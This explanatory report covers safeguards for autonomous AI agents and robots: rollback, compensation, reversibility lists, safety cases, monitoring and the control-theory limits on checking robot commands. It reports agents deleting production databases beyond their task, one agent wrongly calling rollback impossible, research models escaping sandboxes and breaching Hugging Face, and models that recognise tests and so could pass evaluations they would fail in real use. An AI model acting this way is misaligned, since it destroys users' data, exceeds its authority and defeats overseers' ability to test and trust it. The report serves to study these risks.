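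Harmful actions by a fast agent have to be detected very quickly to limit the damage. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. If it deleted them at a steady rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700. An automatic stop, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use, can act sooner than a person.

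The relation describes many small harms that add up. If a single action can delete an entire database, a rate cap won't prevent the loss, so engineers have to restrict what one action can do or make sure they can reverse it.

### Reviewing the result instead of the action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this view for language models in *GoEX*. In their "post-facto validation", a person judges what an action did after it has run. They argued that people find code hard to understand and can often judge its results more easily. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but conceded that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

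The prototype GoEX offered two kinds of undo for databases. In the first, the language model writes a reverse operation alongside each operation, and GoEX tests the pair on a small mock database. This relies on the model getting the reversal right. In the second, the database holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. The database can guarantee this kind of undo, but other users may have to wait. Holding the transaction open also amounts to a checkpoint, because the change isn't final until the user approves it.

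For online services, GoEX used a table to look up how to reverse each request, for example by deleting a sent message. If the table had no entry, the model proposed a reversal, and GoEX recorded whether it worked. Patil and colleagues described this as letting the model be wrong at most once, which is acceptable for a chat message but not for a payroll.

"GoEX: Perspectives and Designs Towards a Runtime for Autonomous LLM Applications" acknowledges that nobody can reliably unsend an email. For actions that can't be undone, it proposes "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's access so that the worst case is tolerable. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account. The prototype limits access crudely. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and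 grants access only to that one.

### Rollback and compensation since 2024

Later systems borrow more from databases. *POLAR* (2026) traces one line of work to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Unlike an undo, compensation can leave effects behind, such as a cancellation fee. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task.

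STRATUS, also from 2025, repairs failing cloud services. It treats each attempted repair as a transaction and measures how severe the fault is. If the attempt makes things worse, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, most recent first. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Retrying from a safe state probably helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of undo from that of the rest of the design.

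*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines rollback with a delay. The system makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outward-facing actions, such as messages, in an outbox until it has validated the task as a whole. This gives a reviewer more context than a single tool call would, but this is still a prior check. As with edit automata, an agent that needs a reply to its email is stuck while the email is in the outbox.

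Evidence from everyday use is less encouraging. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism on an agent's real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the rest. Rollback succeeded fully in one of 15 cases. One user of the coding agent Aider lost their own unsaved changes when they undid a bad edit. Another, using Kilo Code, found that reverting the main agent's edits left those of its sub-agents in place. Logs did better because they let people work out what had happened and repair the damage. Of 25 reports involving logs, seven described a full recovery and none an outright failure.

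Hapuarachchi notes that most of the reports come from public issue trackers, where people write when something breaks, so these figures are not failure rates. The study also found that none of the 38 agent products it examined could compensate for effects in outside systems, although several research prototypes could. That finding doesn't depend on the reports.

Databases are easier to restore. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran them on four relational databases, with no AI involved. Each vendor's minimum recommended backup setup undid every loss of protected records. They attempted recovery immediately and in some cases again after ten minutes, so the result doesn't cover damage that goes unnoticed for weeks.

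The experimenters also gave small language models ordinary tasks that contained hazards, with no backups beyond what each database keeps by default. The share of trials that permanently destroyed original records ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra to 11% on Valkey. Much of the difference came from a default setting that makes Cassandra take a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The way the experimenters had laid out the data also contributed to Valkey's figure.

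The agents' own reports were a poor way to detect damage. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had already used all its allowed turns. Someone who relies on fast detection therefore needs to monitor the database directly.

### Production data that agents deleted

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, its coding agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and left PocketOS with a three-month-old backup. The founder spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

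Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

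Kaya and colleagues summarise this case and two others, at the coding platform Replit and at DataTalks.Club. In July 2026, Antipov's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* reported that a Claude Opus 5 agent had mistaken a production database for a test one. The most recent case in the table is the loss of a season of a Swedish television series. Unnamed sources blame an AI agent, but the broadcaster attributes the loss to human factors and a failed backup, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

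| Case | What disappeared | What people recovered | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Production database | The data | The platform's rollback, which the agent had called impossible |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Production database and its automated snapshots | The data, a day later | A snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database and the backups beside it | Apparently everything | The provider's off-site backups |
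| A developer's database, July 2026 | Production database | Part of the data | Backups that saved only some of it |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Finished edit of a season | None of the edit, though the raw footage survived | A backup system that failed |

In the first three cases, the data survived because a copy or a rollback existed beyond the agent's reach. A backup on the same volume as the database was of little use because one action destroyed both.

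The owners of two of these databases also depended on help from a provider, which other customers haven't always received. About two weeks before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API call, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Another customer lost data to a command run inside the database and asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the company's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not commands run within it (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Neither customer mentioned an agent, but an agent could have made either mistake.

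Backups also expire. Railway's *Backups* lists a retention period of six days for daily backups and 27 days for weekly ones. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup contains the corruption, and the owner needs an older weekly one, if one exists. In one support case, the database was already empty when every backup was made, and Railway's staff had to recover the data another way. The last term in the loss relation, I, can therefore grow the longer the damage goes undetected.

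### Harms that finish before anyone notices

Stopping an agent a second after it publishes a secret, sends copies of private files elsewhere, or physically injures someone changes little, because the harm is already done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents damaging file systems, found that 40% of the reports with a known outcome described harm that was at least partly unrecoverable, although people are probably more likely to report serious losses.

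Operations engineers can accept all this and still defend most of their view by requiring prior checks only for irreversible actions. That proposal depends on whether someone can list those actions in advance.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes by whether their effects can be undone. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The lowest class, which includes read-only tools, contains 333 tools. Of the other 203, 115 are in the highest class, which covers actions nobody can undo. More than half the tools that change something would therefore need a prior check. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 0.8% of actions being irreversible, because agents may use those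 tools rarely.

The classification is uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft list for 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an effect, such as whether to include a notification sent incidentally by an action. Tests also showed that reversibility depends on circumstances. Restoring a file from a snapshot undid the agent's edit but erased a colleague's later work. The listed way of undoing a Git commit failed to restore everything when a merge was pending. Railway's deletion call was irreversible until the company added a delay, so a list that was correct before the change would have become outdated.

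An action can also become irreversible in effect because of what the agent did earlier, as when it sends a message after reading the password file. Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a guard that tracks whether the agent has read data. They replayed recorded benchmark runs to compare the guard with a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. The guard would have required approval in all 29 attacks where they could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. But it didn't reduce the work of reviewing. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, about once in every five calls, compared with 1,895 times for the simpler rule.

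Engineers may not need a complete list of dangerous actions. Waghmare and Sufi put any tool they don't recognise in the highest class, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. Engineers then have to list only the actions they have shown to be reversible, and a gap in the list leads to an unnecessary approval instead of a leak. They can also make more actions reversible by adding delays and backups, as Railway did.

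This approach works for software agents whose irreversible actions can be delayed, but not for actions that are both irreversible and impossible to intercept, such as a robot arm striking someone between two commands. Engineers can limit the arm's speed and force to reduce the harm, but no recovery procedure will undo the injury.

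## The view that unchecked action requires a trustworthy system or no deployment

When nobody can block an action or repair the harm it does, safety depends on the system not attempting harmful actions. Some people conclude that checks can only supplement good behaviour, so a system should act unchecked only if its developers can rely on its goals and habits. Others add that nobody should use the system for tasks that require unchecked action until its developers can show that it meets this standard.

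The reasoning starts from a simple relation:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

P(attempt) is the chance that the system tries something harmful during a task, whether on purpose or by mistake. P(success | attempt) is the chance that nothing stops it. Suppose a system attempts harm in one task in 10,000 and a monitor blocks nine attempts out of ten. Harm then occurs in one task in 100,000. If the monitor cannot intercept the actions and every attempt succeeds, the rate rises to one in 10,000. Developers would have to make the system ten times less likely to attempt harm to bring the rate back to one in 100,000.

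### Alignment first, monitoring second

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) called alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". OpenAI's account of preparing for the release also put a very high standard of alignment first and detecting and containing unauthorised actions second.

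OpenAI still put substantial resources into monitoring, which it applied to all tool use in Astra's external deployment. But a monitor helps only against the misbehaviour it detects, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The technology news site The Stack reported that shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling at full speed for much longer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

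### What a safety case would contain

Developers who want to rely on a system's behaviour need a way to justify doing so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

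OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on tasks. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable.

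The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards under three headings, each of which suggests evidence for a safety case:

- **Alignment training.** Developers would show that training has not rewarded cheating. AI agents and people would check the training data, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely pleases them.
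- **Containment.** Developers would repeatedly try to break out of their own sandboxes, using versions of the model saved during training. They would also test every service the model could touch.
- **Monitoring.** Developers would keep transcripts that nobody can alter and run a live monitor that misses few misaligned actions. Urgent alerts would reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

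These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. A hospital that wanted a robot to lift patients out of bed without a check on each movement would need a different case, and the three kinds of evidence would not carry equal weight in it. Evidence of containment, such as limits on speed and force, would show how badly the robot could hurt someone. Evidence of monitoring would show how soon staff would learn of an injury, which might protect the next patient but not the one already hurt. Only evidence about the robot's behaviour would show how likely it is to drop or strike a patient.

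To make its case, the hospital would therefore have to state the highest acceptable rate of injury, present results from conditions like those on the ward, and explain why those results should hold in real use. It would also have to list the changes that would end the approval, such as retraining the model or using the robot with a new kind of patient. Evidence for this robot on this ward would not justify using the same model to drive an ambulance.

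### Why a clean test record may prove little

By the 3/n rule described earlier, 30,000 tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 10,000. This estimate works reasonably well for mistakes. An agent that misreads an instruction does so without detecting the error, so it should misread similar instructions about as often in a realistic test as in real use.

The rule is much weaker for deliberate harm if the system can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises a share d of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other tests provide evidence about what it does when it takes a situation to be real, so the upper bound on its rate of harmful attempts in such situations becomes:

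q ≈ 3 / ((1 − d) × n)

If the system recognises 90% of 30,000 tests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful attempts rises to one in 1,000. If it recognises 99%, the bound is one in 100, so an agent with a perfect test record could make 100 harmful attempts a day if it handled 10,000 tasks a day. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound. The actual rate could be lower than these bounds, since a system that recognises tests may behave just as well outside them.

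Developers cannot observe d directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often Astra reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that this measure covers only what the model writes down. It would miss a case where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. The most important tests may also be the easiest to recognise, because an unguarded opportunity to do serious harm can look staged.

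Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it might behave well in order to pass. In OpenAI's simulation of more ordinary work, using over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests an improvement, but the remaining rate may still be unacceptable. Astra's written reasoning also contains less incriminating information, so if the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to missed cases. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

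Evidence from real use would help, as it did when researchers measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road. The cars' software had recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen had this behaviour built in deliberately, while an AI system would more likely acquire it in training. But an AI system that acts unchecked in a real-world trial can do harm. Developers can avoid this by giving the system real inputs while someone else acts, and recording what it would have done. A robot might still detect the arrangement, because its camera images would not match the effects of its own commands.

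### The halts of 2026

Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 resemble this view. In August, it paused some training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as keeping its largest planned run on hold while it sought, among other things, more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. In September, it halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model gained unauthorised access to the internet.

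Later that month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it told users about the work it had done.

The September halt had ended by December 2026, but some restrictions remained. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In mid-November, it still held that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI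 did not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned and instead launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

OpenAI ended the September pause after teams of AI agents had searched for ways out of its sandboxes and it had fixed the flaws they found. This was mainly evidence about containment, not the models' goals. The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the refusal position better because it depended on how the model behaved.

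OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Altman and Brockman have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't specify how the thresholds would be enforced. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on whether people can monitor the models, so a company might meet them without proving that its models have good goals.

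### Limits on weapons and the EU's rules on oversight

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to refuse some uses of autonomous weapons outright. Since 2021, it has called for binding international rules on these weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike.

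The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and confine them to situations where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

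Better evidence could in principle lift the ban on an unpredictable weapon by making its effects predictable. The ban on targeting people would remain, because the Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its rules on civilian systems are less strict about individual actions. Once the rules for high-risk AI apply, Article 14 will require providers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

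Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. A robot with a reliable stop procedure might therefore comply even if nobody could intercept its individual commands. It is less clear whether oversight is effective if people usually stop the robot only after it has injured someone.

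### The case for several layers

Many engineers would rather not rely on a single safeguard, especially one as hard to measure as alignment. If training, containment and detection each failed to prevent a serious harm one time in ten, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. Training alone would have to fail 100 times less often to match that.

OpenAI now describes its own approach in similar terms. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company explains that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain wider access in deployment.

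Some evidence suggests that detection can work quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran its new monitors on the records of July's more serious incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after learning about the attack.

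A warning 30 hours ahead is ample time to shut down a computer, but a response that takes 18 minutes comes too late for a patient whom a robot has just struck. The layers may also fail together. Ordinary mistakes could plausibly affect each layer independently, since a misread instruction has no connection with a broken sandbox. Independence is much less plausible for a capable system that intends harm, because the ability that lets it recognise a test may also let it recognise a monitor.

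When nobody can stop or reverse an action, the useful safeguards are mostly the system's own reliability and physical limits on what it can do. Engineers can tighten those limits until even a malicious system could do little damage, but a robot made too weak to hurt patients probably couldn't lift them either.

### What refusal costs

The first developer to refuse deployment can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common standards would reduce this disadvantage, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in having its rivals slow down too.

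In some uses, a strict rule against unchecked action would lead to deaths. It would have prohibited the automatic system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, and it would prohibit implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart without waiting for a doctor. But these devices do one narrow job and cannot recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. People can therefore accept these devices and refuse unproven general-purpose models without contradiction.

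The choice is harder when a general model would save more lives than a narrow device. Suppose the model would prevent 50 more deaths a year, but there is a 1% chance that its test record is misleading and it would cause 10,000 deaths within the year. The expected loss is 100 lives, so not deploying the model is better. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10 lives and deploying it is better. Tests may not be able to tell these two probabilities apart.

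If using the model in only a tenth of hospitals reduced benefit and harm in proportion, the comparison between them would stay the same, though staff might discover a problem while it was still small. A physical limit that reduced the worst case to 1,000 deaths without reducing the benefit would favour deployment even at the 1% estimate.

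## Whether a check fits inside continuous robot control

A robot that lifts patients uses feedback to keep its balance. Many times a second, sensors measure how its body is leaning and moving, and a controller computes the next motor command from that measurement. Each command suits only the state produced by the previous one. If a reviewer holds a command for a second before approving it, the robot corrects a lean that no longer exists.

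While a command is held for checking, the motors must repeat the last command, hold their position or go limp, and an engineer has to choose which. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes such a choice for a VLA on a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot's base accepts only instantaneous commands, so while the model computes, a small program sends commands 50 times a second to hold the body's pitch steady and set its velocity to zero. A four-legged robot can reasonably wait this way, but a two-legged robot in mid-stride can't unless another controller keeps it upright. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) points out that a robot is already acting while its model computes and cannot pause.

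### How fast a balancing robot falls

Engineers often model a balancing body as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ground. Suppose the weight is 1 m above the ankles. (A uniform stick 1.5 m tall falls at the same rate.) For a small lean θ, the equation of motion is:

θ″ = (g/l) θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and l is the height of the weight. The further the body leans, the faster its lean accelerates, so an uncorrected error grows in proportion to e^(λt), with the growth rate:

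λ = √(g/l) ≈ 3.1 per second

The error doubles every 0.22 seconds, so it grows by 6% in a 20-millisecond control period and about 500-fold during a two-second review. If the robot starts at rest, the error grows about half as much during the review, but a lean of 0.1 degrees would still reach about 26 degrees.

A better controller cannot remove this problem. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, studied a person balancing a stick on one hand. In their linear model, the worst-case amplification of measurement errors is at least e^(λτ) whatever the controller does, where τ is the total delay between measuring the stick's position and moving the hand. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, this minimum is 1.06. With 0.3 seconds, which they give as typical for a person working by eye, it is about 2.6. With two seconds, it is about 500, so a 1 mm measurement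 error could make the body sway by half a metre.

Readers can test part of this by balancing an extendable pointer at different lengths. A shorter pointer is harder to balance because its tilt grows faster. For the same reason, a small robot leaves even less time for a check than a tall one.

### Growth rate times delay

Control engineers have rules of thumb for how much delay an unstable machine can tolerate. *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (Automatic Control LTH, Lund University, 2019) gives two for the control loop's crossover frequency, which is roughly the fastest disturbance the loop can correct. This frequency must exceed the growth rate λ, because the controller has to act faster than the machine falls. The delay τ also requires it to stay below about 1.6/τ. Both conditions can be met only if λτ is less than about 1.6.

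That leaves no margin. *Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles* cites a classical rule that the loop should respond at least twice as fast as the machine falls. If engineers apply this to the crossover frequency, the limit becomes:

λτ < 0.8

The example robot's total delay, including sensing and computing, must be under about a quarter of a second. The Lund lecture gives a growth rate of about 2.6 per second for a bicycle and rider. With the same 0.3-second delay, the growth rate times the delay (λτ) is about 0.8 for the cyclist and 0.9 for someone balancing the 1 m pendulum by eye. People can do both with practice. For a two-second review of the robot's commands, λτ is 6.3.

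Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, applied similar reasoning to aircraft in a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*. He started from a result known as Bode's integral:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = πλ

|S(iω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω. Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others, and the faster the machine falls, the more amplification there must be in total. Stein compared it to dirt, which engineers can move around but cannot get rid of.

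Stein's example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Grauer reworked the example for NASA in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. At the design point, an uncorrected error grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. Stein took 40 radians per second as the highest frequency at which the hardware could respond as intended. From these numbers he calculated that feedback would amplify the worst disturbances about 1.7 times. Guaranteeing the usual military safety margin would have meant reducing that figure to 1.3, which by his formula required hardware about twice as fast. Stein recalled that design teams had argued for years about what they were doing wrong, when the problem was that the aircraft was "almost too unstable to be reasonably controlled".

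Grauer found that Stein's figure of 40 was fair but his explanation of it was wrong. The limit came mainly from the actuators and the control law, not from the bending of the airframe or the speed of the computer. Grauer also concluded that the method is too imprecise to set design requirements. Detailed models of the aircraft give a more direct measure of the time available for a check. In one fast, low-altitude condition, the X-29's control loop had a phase margin of 35 degrees at 14.3 radians per second, so about 43 milliseconds of extra delay would have made the aircraft unstable. A pilot couldn't have approved each correction in that time. The pilot commanded a pitch rate or an acceleration, and the computer moved the control surfaces.

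### How little information balancing needs

A reviewer might be too slow for two reasons: they take too long to respond, or they can't take in and send enough information. The data-rate theorem separates these. For a noise-free linear system, it gives the lowest rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable machine stable. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the earliest versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) gives the minimum for a continuously moving machine with one unstable direction:

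R ≥ λ / ln 2 bits per second

Each bit can halve the range of positions where the body might be, and falling doubles that range every 0.22 seconds, so the pendulum needs about 4.5 bits a second. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that one bit per measurement is enough if the error less than doubles between measurements, even with random disturbances. Most of these bits encode only whether the body is leaning left or right, but occasionally one encodes whether the lean has exceeded the expected range.

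A person who presses one of two keys five times a second sends five bits a second, which is more than the minimum needed to keep the robot upright. Deciding whether a movement will hurt someone takes much more information, but even a reviewer who could take in any amount of it would not finish before the robot fell.

Delay also raises the amount of information required. In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019), Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti balanced a plywood pendulum 18 cm long with two small propellers. Its growth rate was 7.3 per second, so the theorem requires 10.6 bits a second. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far, so the timing of a message also carried information. With delays of up to 6 milliseconds, one-bit messages were enough, and they measured only 8.7 bits a second in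 the messages themselves. With delays of up to 15 milliseconds, each message needed seven bits. *Event-triggered stabilization of disturbed linear systems over digital channels* (2018) shows that large delays push the required rate above the theorem's minimum with this scheme.

### How often current robots issue commands

Most new humanoid robots divide control among layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three. The slowest interprets the scene and instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". A second network turns camera images and touch readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. A third, with 10 million parameters, handles balance and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second.

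Research systems have a similar structure. *WB-WAM* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid whose model plans about a second of movement at a time. *Language-Forcing* (2026) reports a new plan every 0.4 seconds, and *ω-0* (2026) describes a planning model that takes about 0.14 seconds per run. *ReactiveBFM* (2026) gives the rates required for a planner and a balance controller that both run on the robot's own computer.

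| System | New plans per second | Body commands per second | Motor commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 02 | Not given | 200 | 1,000 |
| *WB-WAM* | 1 | 50 | 500 |
| *Language-Forcing* | 2.5 | 50 | Not given |
| *ω-0* | About 7 at most | Not given | Not given |
| *ReactiveBFM* | 1.6 | 50 | Not given |

Planning rates also depend on the model and the computer. On one Nvidia A100 processor, *MotionWAM* (2026) measured 6.5 plans a second from GR00T-N1.7, a newer relative of the model in the sponge and drawer experiments. It measured 0.7 plans a second from a model that has to generate a video of the predicted future before it acts.

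Some learned controllers are faster still. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published a neural network that shapes the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It sets the voltages on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Nobody can approve each command individually, but each experiment lasts only a few seconds, so operators can approve the whole experiment before it starts.

Checks also run at different speeds. Among the defences that Li and colleagues survey, a large model makes about one judgement a second, while a simple filter makes about 100 corrections a second. The camera-based filter that follows moving obstacles takes 49 milliseconds per step, which is ten times too slow for Helix 02's joint targets.

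A balance controller leaves little time for a check. On a Jetson Orin, a common robot computer, the controller in *ReactiveBFM* takes 12.8 of the 20 milliseconds it is allowed, which leaves about 7 for a check that has to run after it on the same computer. Without optimised software, the controller takes 62.7 milliseconds and misses its deadline. The system's planner only needs to run every 625 milliseconds and takes 196, which leaves more than 400 for a check. An automatic check can therefore fit between the planner and the balance controller, but a person's two-second review cannot.

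### Checking a chunk before it runs

A checker can hold an action chunk, because the robot can carry on with the previous one in the meantime.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a checker in *Pre-VLA*. A frozen multimodal model turns the instruction, the camera images, the robot's joint states and the proposed chunk into numerical summaries. A small network uses these to estimate how likely the chunk is to be acceptable and how much it would improve the robot's chances of finishing the task. If the estimates are too low, the system has the VLA generate another chunk, up to a limit on computing time. To create training data, Sun and colleagues recorded a robot learning by trial and error and scored each chunk by how well things went afterwards. They lowered the scores of chunks that came shortly before a collision or a dropped object.

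On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the checker raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%, so the robot still failed most of its tasks. Sun and colleagues also report that the checker let through only 2% of invalid actions in a separate test, but "invalid" here mostly means likely to make the task fail. A chunk of actions that hands a knife to a child, handle first, could therefore score well.

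Pre-VLA's check takes 184 milliseconds per chunk. The robot in *Language-Forcing* takes 91 milliseconds to produce a chunk and then runs 20 of its 48 actions, which lasts 0.4 seconds. By the end, it is acting on an image about 0.49 seconds old, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in that time. Adding a check as long as Pre-VLA's would make the image about 0.68 seconds old, and the person would have moved more than 0.9 m. If the checker rejected the first chunk and accepted a second, the two rounds would take 0.55 seconds, and the robot would have to fill the gap with the unused end of its previous chunk, which is based on an even older image. These figures come from different models and probably different hardware, so they only show the rough size of the delay.

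Developers choose the length of a chunk with this trade-off in mind. A longer chunk gives a checker more of the movement to examine and more time to examine it, but the robot reacts later to changes. The robot in *ω-0* runs only 8 of its 25 planned actions before it looks again. The developers of the four-legged robot found that planning one second ahead made its movements jerky, because each plan replaced the last before the motion could settle, so they chose two seconds. The time limits that rule out slow checks can also rule out the model's own reasoning. The same developers turned off a feature that lets the model reason about depth before it acts, because the robot couldn't wait for it.

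Checking chunks also leaves gaps. The balance controller adjusts the planned movement to fit the robot's actual state, so the robot may not do exactly what the checker approved. In *WB-WAM*, the planned body movements pass through a tracking controller, but the hand movements bypass its encoder and are sent directly as joint commands. A monitor that read only the encoder's input would miss the hand movements.

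*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* describes a design that would widen this gap. It takes the large vision-language model out of the fast control loop, so developers can make that model bigger while barely slowing control. A large checker could also run outside the loop. But if the robot didn't wait for the checker's result, the movements being checked would be observable-only actions, and the checker could influence only later movements.

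### Stopping a robot that has to balance

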